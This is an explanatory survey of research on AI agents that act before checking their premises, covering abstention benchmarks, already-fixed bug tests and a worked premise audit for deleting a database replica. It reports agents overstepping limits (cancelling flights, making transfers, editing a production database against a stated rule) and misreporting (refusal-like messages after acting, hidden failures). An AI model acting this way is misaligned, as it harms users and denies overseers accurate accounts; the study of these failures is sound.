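The 17 models averaged 45.7 percent across 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version where the agent should act and one where it should abstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4 percent, a tie for the best score given one attempt per task and a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Inability to do the work explains only part of these results, because models passed 80.6 percent of the should-act versions on average but only 59.1 percent of the should-abstain versions. There is no human baseline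 to show how a careful engineer would score.

Agents scored lowest, averaging 28 percent, in the conflicting evidence category, where a tool's result contradicts the instruction or another tool. This category is also the closest to a false premise. In the categories where an agent could discover the problem only by using its tools, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had already returned the warning, so more reading would not have prevented them. Zhao and colleagues blamed ignored signals for only 4.1 percent of the failures they studied. Much of the difference is probably because Liu and colleagues deliberately placed a warning in each environment.

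The models also were not noticeably more careful when an action would change something. When they should have abstained, they did so in 58.5 percent of the tasks that involved a write and 61.8 percent of those that asked only for a report.

Some agents acted first and objected afterwards, which Liu and colleagues call *post-hoc abstention*. For example, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the customer without a flight. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. In these cases the agent's final message can read like a refusal even though the change has gone through, so a supervisor has to check the action log.

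This pattern appeared in 115 should-abstain runs (2.6 percent), although GPT-5.1's rate was about 10 percent on tasks that involved a write. Agents more often went ahead without objecting, in 19.7 percent of should-abstain runs.

### From sandboxes to live systems

A team can't use any of these percentages to predict how often its own agent will damage a live system. Benchmark designers choose tasks hard enough to separate good models from bad ones, and two thirds of the runs in the command-line study failed. An agent that restarts the same service every morning presumably fails far less often. The studies also count a website in the wrong folder the same as a deleted database, so they don't measure how many false premises would lead to an irreversible change.

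Sandboxes also remove some difficulties. In the environments that Liu and colleagues built, as in the STRIPS planner's model, only the agent's actions change anything during a run, so nobody else can make a premise false after the agent has checked it.

None of the four studies covers the strongest models now available. The command-line runs date from May 2025 onwards, Do and colleagues used models from 2025, and the newest models in the paired tests were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Wang and colleagues tested the most recent models in the four studies, from August and September 2026, but these were fairly small open-weight models.

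In their results, the number of failed runs in which a false claim caused a defect fell from 44 to 24 in 100 between DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and from 32 to 27 between Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. The newer models made more false claims in total because they reasoned at much greater length, but they also completed more tasks.

Models have improved less consistently at holding back. Newer Claude and Gemini models scored 13 and 22 points higher, respectively, than older ones on the should-abstain tasks. OpenAI's models fell from 69.8 percent for GPT-5 to 61.1 percent for GPT-5.5, while their score on the should-act tasks rose. A team that upgrades its model can therefore expect the new one to finish more tasks, but would have to test separately whether it stops when a premise fails.

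## Why do agents act before they have checked?

Researchers and engineers have given five reasons why agents act before they check: the wording of the task, training that rewards changes, a bias inside the model, a habit of assuming that systems start out empty, and urgency. The evidence is strongest for the wording, because experiments that changed only the wording also changed the agents' behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested the training explanation directly, and the evidence that urgency is a cause comes mainly from one developer's log.

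### Reports of bugs that no longer exist

A bug report can stay open after somebody fixes the bug during other work. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, built a benchmark called FixedBench to test how agents handle such reports. They took 200 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, applied the developers' fix to the code, and gave the agent the original report. Every task therefore rested on the false premise that the bug still existed, and the right response was to leave the code alone. Agents could add tests or edit documentation without penalty.

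The researchers ran five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B) in four harnesses. Depending on the model, agents made unneeded changes to the code in 35 to 65 percent of cases. The conditions were favourable for checking first, since the software was ready to run and the newest entry in the project's change history was the fix itself.

They then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone, with a margin of error of up to 7 points.

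| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone (the default) | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then either fix it or, if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The third instruction requires a check, yet it did not help Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. This may be because the request for a reproduction is followed by "Then fix the issue", which presupposes that there is an issue. An agent that follows the instruction literally has to change something whatever the check finds. The fourth instruction requires the same check but states that leaving the code alone is a valid result.

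Gloaguen and colleagues also had a language model label what Sonnet did in each run. Under the third instruction, the agent recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5 percent of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5 percent, so in at least 14 percent of runs it recognised the fix and edited the code anyway. Under the fourth instruction, the two figures were almost equal, at 81.0 and 80.5 percent. Human readers disagreed with about a fifth of the labels the model assigned.

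Under the default instruction, Sonnet tried to reproduce the bug before editing in only 42.5 percent of runs. It also made edits after recognising that the bug was gone, which more checking would not have prevented. Of the default runs that ended in an unneeded edit, 87 percent changed code unrelated to the reported bug, and 47 percent included a change that had no effect on what the program did.

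Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran a smaller version of the same test with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model got ten already-fixed tasks five times and edited the correct code in 60 to 90 percent of its runs. GPT-5 did best, leaving the code alone in 40 percent. All four models ran in the same minimal harness, so the vendors' own harnesses can't fully explain the unnecessary edits.

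Newer models also seem to judge actions well when asked only to judge them. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a proposed action and asked whether to allow, block or defer it. Claude Opus 5 answered correctly in 97.7 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 96.5 percent. In other tasks, the same models had to gather the evidence themselves and then take exactly one correct action, and they succeeded in 60.3 and 52.7 percent of cases. These tasks are harder in several ways, so the wording can't account for the whole gap. But agents usually carried out a single action correctly once they had all the required evidence, and the failures often came earlier, when they acted on incomplete evidence.

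Agents mostly have trouble deciding whether to make a change at all, rather than changing too much code in general. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, a 2026 study of 7,660 successful runs, found that about 11 percent of the code units in an agent's patch were unneeded. On the set of tasks that FixedBench is drawn from, 11 of 18 models left less unneeded code than the human developers had.

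### Permission to stop has a cost

The fourth instruction, which gave the agent permission to stop, did no measurable harm on ordinary unfixed bugs, but it did when an earlier fix had failed. Gloaguen and colleagues tested it on 150 tasks where a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had already applied a fix that didn't work, so the agent still needed to change the code. Under the default instruction, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7 percent of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3 percent. With permission to stop, the figures rose to 81.3 and 93.6 percent.

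More surprisingly, Sonnet by default edited 35 percent of the projects that needed no change but only 29 percent of those that did. GPT-5.4 mini showed a wider gap, at about 40 and 23 percent. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a bias towards action alone would not produce this pattern. It seems more likely that the agents saw a recent change that appeared to address the bug report and assumed the bug was fixed, which is another unchecked premise.

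A team that adds such an instruction to a maintenance agent should therefore expect it to make fewer pointless edits but wrongly declare more faults closed. Wrongly closing a fault may be the worse error during an outage, as a later section discusses. Testing only on stale reports would hide this error, so the paired tasks described in the previous section, where an agent must act in one version and abstain in the other, are a better design.

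More reasoning did not help much on FixedBench either. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to extra high, its rate of correct abstention rose from 61.5 to 65.8 percent, well within the margin of error. They conclude that agents need to be told that doing nothing is a valid outcome. This conclusion fits the runs in which the agent already knew the bug was gone, but other experiments have found large gains from reasoning when the agent still had something to discover.

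### Why explaining the bug first did not help

An alternative is to make the agent explain itself before it edits. Mehta tried two such prompts on 50 tasks that each contained a real bug. One told the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its plan for the fix, and the other told it to write and run a small failing test first.

| Model | No extra prompt | State the bug first | Write a test first |
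|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.2% fixed | 64.8% | not tried |
| GPT-5 | 44.4% fixed | 46.0% | 44.0% |

The failures were systematic, and a pause would not have caught them. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed. Failed patches for the same task were also far more alike than patches for different tasks, which suggests that the agent misread the report in the same way each time.

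In one task, a Python library silently converted a certain kind of data to another type when a user added it to a table, and the right fix was to delete the four lines responsible. Claude thought the task was to add a warning while keeping the old behaviour. It spent 30 to 50 steps on the warning in each of five runs and failed every time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps. If either agent had been asked to state its understanding of the task first, it would probably have stated this misunderstanding clearly.

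The test-writing prompt also lengthened GPT-5's average run from 10.5 to 17.2 steps. Success rose by 4 to 6 points on three projects and fell by 8 and 10 points on the other two, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Mehta attributes the losses on the harder projects to the effort used on the extra steps.

Mehta's results with these prompts don't contradict the FixedBench result, because Mehta never tried the prompts on the already-fixed tasks. They suggest that a check is of little use if the agent bases it on the same reading of the task that needs checking. In the replay experiment by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the message gave the agent the correct fact, and the agent usually repaired the linked defect.

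### Does training reward making changes?

Gloaguen and colleagues think the tendency to edit probably comes from *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and developers strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. They argue that the coding tasks used in this training mostly require a change. A typical task comes with tests that fail on the original code and pass after a correct fix, so an agent that submits nothing scores zero. Over many thousands of such tasks, the model would learn to produce a patch. It would gain nothing from checking whether a patch was needed, and the extra steps might even make it fail the task.

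The premise about the tasks is plausible. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the source of the FixedBench tasks, includes a bug report only if at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it. Developers build training tasks in much the same way. The argument also explains why agents stop more readily once they are told that stopping counts as success.

A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one on the usual tasks and the other on a mix that includes some already-fixed bugs, and compare them on FixedBench. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Gloaguen and colleagues call their explanation only likely.

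Indirect evidence suggests that training can at least shift this kind of tendency. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports an experiment in which models and people played a game in rounds and could keep or change their answer each time. The models changed their answers far more often than people did, even when keeping them would have helped the group. Further reinforcement learning reduced the habit. But that doesn't show what caused it, and results from a game may not apply to agents changing a database.

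### A lean towards calling tools

The closest thing to a test of the training argument is a study of models' internal workings, *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026). It gave six small open-weight models requests along with a set of tools. Some requests needed a tool call, while others lacked a detail that the model should have asked for. For example, one user asked for music on Spotify without naming the song or the device, and the model called the tool anyway. The six models called a tool in 92 to 99 percent of the cases that required it, but responded correctly in only 2 to 42 percent of the cases that didn't.

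To find out why, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They picked out features that were more active just before the model called a tool, and others that were more active just before it asked a question. The difference between the average activity of the two groups is the margin, *m*. They then fitted this formula:

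probability of a call = σ(β*m* + β₀)

Here σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, β is how strongly the margin affects the decision, and β₀ is an offset that doesn't depend on the margin. If only the balance between the two groups mattered, β₀ would be zero, and a model with equal activity in both groups would call a tool half the time. In Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted probability of a call with equal activity was 89 percent. The offset raised the probability of a tool call in all six models.

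The researchers then *steered* each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity while it wrote its answer. They chose the vector's size to shift the margin by −β₀/β, just enough to cancel the offset. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 38 to 55 percent on requests that needed no call and fell from 96 to 92 percent on requests that needed one. Accuracy on the no-call requests rose by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, and steering had almost no effect on the sixth. One of the five, Gemma-3-1B, lost so many valid calls that it did worse overall.

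A one-sentence prompt telling the model to ask when details were missing had a much larger effect, but also a much larger downside. In Ministral-3-8B, it raised no-call accuracy by 45 points and lowered accuracy on valid calls by 56 points. FixedBench found the same trade-off in a less extreme form.

The offset calls for some caution because equal activity in two groups of selected features doesn't necessarily mean equal evidence for calling and asking. The figure of 89 percent at balance therefore depends partly on how the researchers built the scale. When they varied the features and the autoencoder, they nearly always found an offset in the same direction. The steering results are more convincing because steering changed what the models did.

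A bigger problem here is that a tool call is not necessarily a write. A model with this tendency might be too quick to run a read-only query, which on a live system would often be the missing check. The study therefore helps explain why a model acts when it should ask the user, but it does little to explain why an agent changes a system before inspecting it.

A study by Shi and colleagues bears on the training argument. It compared Qwen3.5-4B with the version its developers released before *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training slightly reduced the share of requests on which the model made a tool call when none was needed, from 64.2 to 60.4 percent. In this one small model, at least, post-training did not create the tendency to make unneeded calls. It is unknown whether the same holds for unneeded edits by large coding models, and the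 comparison can't show which earlier part of the training was responsible.

### Taking the system to be empty

Agents also fill gaps in what they know with convenient assumptions. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 47 tasks in seven simulated applications, including a shop, a messaging service and a stock-trading program. The applications' starting contents varied, so agents had to look to know what was there, but they often didn't. In one task, the shopping cart already contained a banana. The agent added the requested items and checked out without looking at the cart, so it bought the banana too.

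Li and colleagues call this the "clean-slate" bias and say it was the most pervasive failure they saw. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55 percent of the tasks, while human volunteers using the same tools completed 94 percent. The model's mistaken changes equaled 4.4 percent of the number it was supposed to make, compared with 0.8 percent for the humans. However, the newest models tested date from around the end of 2025. The researchers didn't examine where the assumption comes from. One guess is that models learn it from training environments that start fresh for every task.

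In the same tests, some models, GPT-5 in particular, showed the opposite fault and gave up after a temporary error that a second attempt would have cleared.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, provide stronger evidence on a related default, that the record on the screen is the only one. In one task a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations carry that name. The researchers kept the request the same and varied what the search returned. This table gives the share of runs, across 16 such tasks, in which the agent went ahead without asking:

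| What the search returned | Earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Going ahead is correct only in the first row. The 36 earlier models mostly had to see the second record before they stopped. Most could report the count correctly when asked separately, and many of those still acted. The three newest models opened the second record whenever the search count included it, and then never acted. This improvement should make some of the older findings in this section look dated. But when the search gave no sign of a second record, the newest models acted as often as if there were only one. More care would not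 have helped them, because the tool's description implied that it listed every match.

Reasoning effort made a large difference in this experiment. At low effort, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in under 10 percent of runs. At high effort, it did so in over 90 percent and acted wrongly in under 5 percent. At that setting, it still acted almost every time when there was only one record. Shi and colleagues also found that switching on reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B's no-call accuracy from 36 to 59 percent, but did not remove the offset. Together with FixedBench, these results suggest that reasoning helps an agent find evidence it would otherwise miss, but helps less when the agent already has the evidence and treats making a change as its job.

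The user's wording also affected how often agents acted wrongly. In a second set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder (or something similar) that still contained an item. When the user didn't mention the contents, 27 of the earlier models deleted it in 67 percent of runs on average, even though the search result gave the number of items. When the user added the false claim "It is empty", the figure fell to 28 percent, apparently because stating the premise gave the agents something to check. In the reservation tasks, however, adding "There is only one" raised wrong actions from 65 to 78 percent among 18 models. The contradiction in the folder task was in the record the agent was about to delete, while in the reservation task it concerned a record the agent hadn't opened.

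Adding a line to the instructions that limited the agent to what the user's words authorised cut wrong actions from 54 to 9 percent when the search returned a count. It also made most of the earlier models act less often when there was only one record and no cause for concern.

### Urgency

The best-known argument about urgency comes from a single developer's account, *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026). Meiklejohn used AI agents to build Zabriskie, an app for people who follow live music. One of its functions checks the clock every minute and marks a concert as live when the starting time has passed. On 2 April 2026 it failed during a concert, and Meiklejohn told Claude Code that the show was on stage and the app wasn't working.

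The agent fetched the address of the production database and manually set the concert's status to "live". This broke a rule in its stored notes that all database changes must go through migrations, scripts that record each change. The concert was also the only case that could have shown whether the corrected code worked, and after the edit nobody could tell whether the code would have set the status correctly. The same function failed three more times that evening. A write can therefore do damage even when it has exactly the intended effect, if it erases evidence needed for a diagnosis.

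Meiklejohn kept a log of the agents' mistakes, which had reached 64 incidents when the post appeared. The categories overlap:

| Category | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Speed over verification | 31 |
| Knew the rule and broke it anyway | 19 |
| Hid or swallowed a failure | 13 |
| Did not consider how users would experience the change | 11 |
| Did not verify an assumption | 9 |

Meiklejohn concludes that urgency makes agents unreliable, and is considering a rule never to tell an agent that something is broken during a live event. The log is too limited to support that conclusion. It covers one project and has no comparison group, so we don't know how often the same agents skipped verification when nothing was urgent. The agents also recorded and categorized the incidents themselves. And the link to urgency depends heavily on what they said when Meiklejohn asked why they had broken a rule. As with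 the confessions after the database deletions, an agent that knows the user was in a hurry can easily cite urgency, whether or not it was the real reason.

Other kinds of pressure have produced mixed results. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers pushed support agents to change an account without valid verification. The customers claimed authority, cited sources or kept asking. Five of the seven models, including both GPT-6 models, never gave in. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) found that agents broke rules under pressure, but in its main experiments the rules conflicted with the goal. For instance, a policy banned flights when only a flight could get the user somewhere in time. An agent that breaks that policy may be responding to the impossible task rather than the deadline.

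*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that urgent wording made nearly all the models it tested write shorter answers to questions. One Llama model used 6 to 10 percent fewer tokens on three sets of questions, with almost no change in accuracy. Answering these questions required no checks on an outside system, so the results don't show whether urgent wording would make an agent skip such checks.

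Meiklejohn's message conveyed urgency, but telling the agent that the show was on stage and the app wasn't working also came close to instructing it to change the status. On FixedBench, an instruction to edit was enough to make agents edit more. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving agents the same fault and request and varying only whether anyone was waiting for the repair.

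## How do you audit the premises of a recommendation?

A person or a program can carry out the premise audit proposed in the first section (a later section covers how well models do this job). The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down the proposed action and the conclusion behind it.
2. List the premises, including those that nobody stated.
3. Keep the essential ones, whose negation would change the action.
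4. Mark each as observed, inferred, assumed or inherited from someone else.
5. For each, name an observation that would refute it.
6. Run the cheapest read that could produce that observation.
7. Proceed, revise the action or stop.

### Deleting a replica that nobody seems to use

Suppose a company keeps its customers' orders in PostgreSQL, a database program. A *primary* server accepts all changes, and *replicas* continuously copy them. An agent looking for savings recommends deleting a replica called `orders-db-2`. It concludes that the replica is an abandoned duplicate because no program has connected to it for 30 days.

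The reviewer first writes down the exact action, which is to delete the server and its disk. "Clean up the replica" is too vague because it could also mean switching the server off, which depends on fewer premises.

Listing the premises is harder, because people rarely write down what seems obvious to them. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, which involves looking for the choices in a plan and asking what would make each one right. The agent chose to delete the server when it could have switched it off. That makes sense only if nobody will want the server back, which raises the questions of whether it has been backed up and whether it holds data that exists nowhere else.

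For the third step, *Assumption Surfacing*, a guide to a similar technique, has readers compare each assumption with its opposite and drop it if the difference would hardly affect their choice. If the replica costs $300 a month and not $400, the team would still delete it, so the price comes off the list. Five premises remain:

| Essential premise | Source | Read | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
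| 1. The server is a replica, not the primary | Inherited from an old wiki page | `SELECT pg_is_in_recovery();` on the server that the delete command names | `f` (false), meaning that the server is not running as a standby |
| 2. Nobody needs to read from it | Inferred from 30 days without a connection | A search of job schedules and program settings for its address | Any match |
| 3. Another standby could take over if the primary failed | Assumed | `SELECT application_name, state FROM pg_stat_replication;` on the primary | No standby listed except this one |
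| 4. It holds nothing that the primary lacks | Inherited from a ticket whose writer called it a duplicate | `SHOW recovery_min_apply_delay;` on the replica | Any delay above zero |
| 5. No backup depends on it | Assumed | The log of last night's backup | This replica as the source |

The first premise can fail because a replica that becomes the primary after the old one breaks down usually keeps its name. The fourth can fail because some teams deliberately keep a replica several hours behind, so that if somebody deletes rows from the primary by mistake, they can still copy them from the replica.

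A premise counts as observed only if somebody has read it directly from the system, and none of these five qualifies. The agent observed an empty connection log, but premise 2 is a conclusion it drew from that log. It is easy to mistake an inference for an observation. Dewar and colleagues give the example "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", which looks like a fact but is a judgment because it rests on indirect measurement.

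The reviewer should record who stated an inherited premise, when, and how they knew it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) tells American military intelligence analysts to rate a source separately from its information, since an excellent source can pass on poor third-hand information. It also recommends repeating the check so that assumptions don't turn into "fact" over time. For example, a wiki page written by a very reliable engineer could predate a change of primary.

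A useful read must give a different result if the premise is false, so querying the connection log again would not help. A single refuted premise is enough to halt the deletion, so the reviewer should start with the reads that take the least time relative to their chance of refuting one. Four of these reads take seconds or minutes, but the search of job schedules might take an hour, so it goes last.

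In this example, premises 1, 3 and 4 hold, but the backup log lists `orders-db-2` as the source. The cloud provider copies the replica's disk every night, which avoids adding load to the primary. Copying a disk doesn't open a database connection, so the connection log was accurate even though the replica was in use. Deleting the replica would have stopped the nightly backups without producing an error that day, and the company might have found out only when it needed a backup, as GitLab did.

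The team can now revise the plan. It could take the backups from the other standby, test a restore, confirm that the existing copies will remain after the server is gone, and then audit the deletion again, this time including the hour-long search. If nobody could find out where the backups came from, the team should stop and ask the server's owner.

### How likely are all five premises to hold?

Suppose that each premise is 95 percent likely to be true and that they are independent, meaning that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. The probability that all five hold is

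0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

An agent that is fairly sure of everything it believes would therefore be wrong about at least one essential premise nearly a quarter of the time.

Premises are rarely independent. Two that come from the same outdated wiki page will tend to fail together. But the probability has a minimum that doesn't depend on independence, because the chance that at least one premise fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances:

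1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.75

The probability that all the premises hold is 0.75 if no two ever fail together, and 0.95 if they always fail together. Assuming independence gives a result close to the worst case.

The 95 percent figure is only an illustration, and real agents may do worse. In the study by Wang and colleagues, at least 9.6 percent of the coding agents' claims were false. If essential premises failed independently at that rate, all five would hold at most about 60 percent of the time. Most of the false claims in the study were harmless, so the 60 percent figure is not an estimate for live systems.

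By the same arithmetic, a partial audit can disappoint. If reads raise the probability of four premises to 99 percent each and the reviewer skips the fifth, the probability that all five hold rises only to 0.99⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.91. The unchecked premise accounts for more than half of the remaining risk.

### Why reviewing the steps misses the error

Like the deletion of the unused storage volume in the first section, this plan would pass a step-by-step review, because none of its steps involves backups.

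The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument helps to locate the error. The *claim* is the conclusion, here that the team should delete the replica. The *grounds* are the facts that support it, here the 30 days without a connection. The *warrant* is the rule that links the two, here that a replica is safe to delete if no program connects to it. A *qualifier* such as "probably" shows how strongly the grounds support the claim, and a *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the warrant fails, such as a backup that copies the disk.

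The agent's grounds were true, but its warrant, the assumption connecting those grounds to its recommendation, was false. The agent never wrote the warrant down, so a reviewer working through its steps had nothing to question. A good way to find unstated premises is to write the warrant as a full sentence and ask when it would fail.

Teams still need to review the steps, because an agent can draw a bad inference from true premises. Suppose that the primary has exactly two standbys. The agent correctly establishes that the company could do without either one as long as it keeps the other, then recommends deleting both. The premises would pass an audit, but the conclusion doesn't follow, and the company would have no standby left. A premise audit also doesn't prevent careless execution, which caused some of the failures in the command-line study by Zhao and colleagues.

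### When the data contains the false premise

An observation can also mislead if the record behind it is incomplete. Will Larson's *Make no assumptions* (2026) gives an example from running a software organisation. Larson pulled records from the company's incident-tracking tool to see how incidents were changing over time. The analysis showed fewer data-related incidents than Larson remembered.

Larson compared the results with the company's Slack discussions and found that the tool had returned only the incidents tagged with a team when the alert fired, which left out about half of the relevant ones. After an agent tagged the rest, the analysis made sense. Larson writes that accepting the first version would have led to "the perfectly wrong conclusion" and perhaps to a project to solve a problem that didn't exist.

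The false premise was that the tool had returned every incident. Checking the calculation would not have exposed this, since it was presumably right for the records it used. Larson caught the error only because the result conflicted with memory. A new employee, or an agent with no experience of the company, would have had nothing to compare the result with. The agents in the reservation experiments were in the same position when a search showed no sign of a second record.

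A reviewer who has no such memory can check the record for something that should be in it. For Larson's data, the reviewer can choose a few incidents from Slack and check that the tool returned them. For the replica, an engineer can connect to it and see whether the connection shows up in the log. If it doesn't, the 30 empty days are little evidence that the replica is unused.

This adds to the audit the premise that the connection log is complete. Anything marked "observed" depends on a similar premise about the tool that recorded it. The reviewer should test that premise whenever the decision depends on something being absent.

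### Do structured techniques improve judgment?

Much of the procedure comes from intelligence work, where analysts reach conclusions from incomplete reports. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce) describes how American agencies began to use *structured analytic techniques*, step-by-step methods for organising their thinking, more after their failures over Iraqi weapons. The second and third steps of the audit resemble one of these techniques, the *key assumptions check*. The analyst writes down the current conclusion, lists everything that must be true for it to hold, and questions each item.

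Richards Heuer of the CIA developed another of these techniques, *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which centers on looking for refuting observations. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, and marks where each item is inconsistent with a hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is considered the most likely. Heuer calls this a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

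Experiments have not supported that description. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use the technique or to work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They received 12 facts about the man, the frequency of each trait in each tribe, and each tribe's share of the population. The researchers calculated that the best answer had a probability of 46 percent.

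| What the analysts did | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The trained analysts did more of what the technique requires, but they were no better at finding the right tribe. One possible reason is that far fewer of them used the population shares (third row), which the technique has no step for using. They also didn't follow the technique closely, since only five based their conclusion on inconsistent evidence alone, as it requires.

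Later work has mostly found no benefit. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises a trial in which 191 law students assessed a suspect's guilt. Those who had learned the technique did no better than those who had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly asked questions that could clear the suspect, and only about a third of the trained students reported using the table.

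The 2024 study also included an experiment that tested 161 university staff and students for *confirmation bias*, which here meant relying only on evidence that supported a hypothesis. The standard table did not reduce this bias, but a table with the hypotheses in rows did. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), which covers six experiments, concludes that the technique as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help.

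Artner and colleagues list some older and more mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments with military analysts and had little effect in the other. Appointing a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group's view, sometimes made people more confident in that view. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether individual techniques correct the errors they target. None of the experiments described here tested the key assumptions check.

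These results are a good reason to doubt that filling in a table improves anyone's judgment, but they are less relevant to an audit that queries the system. The British analysts had all the evidence on paper from the start, so the technique could only help them weigh it. The replica audit worked because the backup log supplied a fact the agent didn't have. The contrast in the previous section between Mehta's prompts and the corrections that Wang and colleagues supplied fits this distinction.

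The law students are a partial exception, because they could choose what evidence to collect and the technique still made no difference. But the untrained students already looked for evidence that might disprove the suspicion, so the technique had less to improve.

A reviewer with limited time should therefore keep the table short and spend the time on the reads. The population shares in the British trial also suggest that people following a procedure may neglect what it leaves out.

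### When can the reviewer stop?

You can always find another premise behind a recommendation. Deleting the replica also assumes that the cloud provider's delete command works as documented and that the company intends to stay in business. In *I applied Audit standards to LLM agents. It reliably exposes hidden assumptions*, an accountant describes having a model break a task into smaller and smaller actions, five levels deep. This produced more than 120 actions, about 70 percent of them without verifiable support. The accountant found the exercise valuable, and many of the gaps were duplicates. But this is one person's experience without a comparison, and few teams would investigate more than 80 gaps before a routine change.

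Keeping only the essential premises makes the list much shorter. Dewar and colleagues use nearly the same test to decide which assumptions are important. They found that the Army's plans assumed it would fight alongside allies. The Army had spent heavily on preparing for this, but the assumption failed the test because the Army's operations would stay the same without allies. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective passed, because the plans would be in serious trouble if those weapons were ineffective.

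Cost then determines which of the essential premises to check. If a read would certainly expose a false premise, it is worth running when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the premise is false, *L* is the loss from acting on it anyway, and *c* is the cost of the read. Suppose that losing the backups would cost the company $50,000 on average. With a 5 percent chance that a backup depends on the replica, the expected loss is $2,500, and reading the backup log costs almost nothing. Asking every employee about private reports that use the replica might take $5,000 of staff time to avoid an expected loss of $100, so the team should skip it. During an outage, *c* also includes the harm of waiting, which a later section weighs.

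Neither rule helps with a premise nobody has thought of. Dewar and colleagues concede that planners can't know when they have found every assumption. The group identified 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, eight of them unstated. Among the examples they published, only the unstated ones arguably passed their test of importance.

The table for the replica has a gap of this kind. A PostgreSQL primary can keep a *replication slot* for a replica, which makes the primary store every change until the replica has received it. If the team deletes the replica but leaves the slot, the primary may go on storing changes until its disk is full and the shop can't take orders. A query of `pg_replication_slots` on the primary would show the slot, but only someone who already knew about slots would think to run it. Once the team learns of the problem, it can add the premise to its list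 for the next deletion.

The team can also choose an action that depends on fewer premises. It could switch the replica off for three months and keep the disk. This gives up part of the saving, but the team can restart the replica if a forgotten report fails. Dewar and colleagues call a precaution against a failed assumption a *hedging action*. Switching the replica off wouldn't remove the danger from the replication slot, because a switched-off replica doesn't receive changes either. But if someone was watching the primary's disk, the team could turn the replica back on before the disk filled.

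## Can a model do the auditing?

A model can do part of the auditing. Models are fairly good at comparing an agent's statements with a log of what the agent did, but poor at judging whether finished work is correct. The problems a reviewing model can catch also depend on where it gets its information. The agent can review its own proposal, a second model can review it, or a reviewer can collect its own evidence.

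In the previous section's example, an agent recommended deleting the replica `orders-db-2` because no program had connected to it for 30 days, but the nightly backup was copying its disk. An agent reviewing itself might notice that an empty connection log doesn't prove a server is unused. A second model shown the same log might notice that too, and might also notice a company rule the agent had forgotten. But neither could learn that the premise was false without opening the backup log.

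| Who reviews | False premises it can catch | False premises it shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
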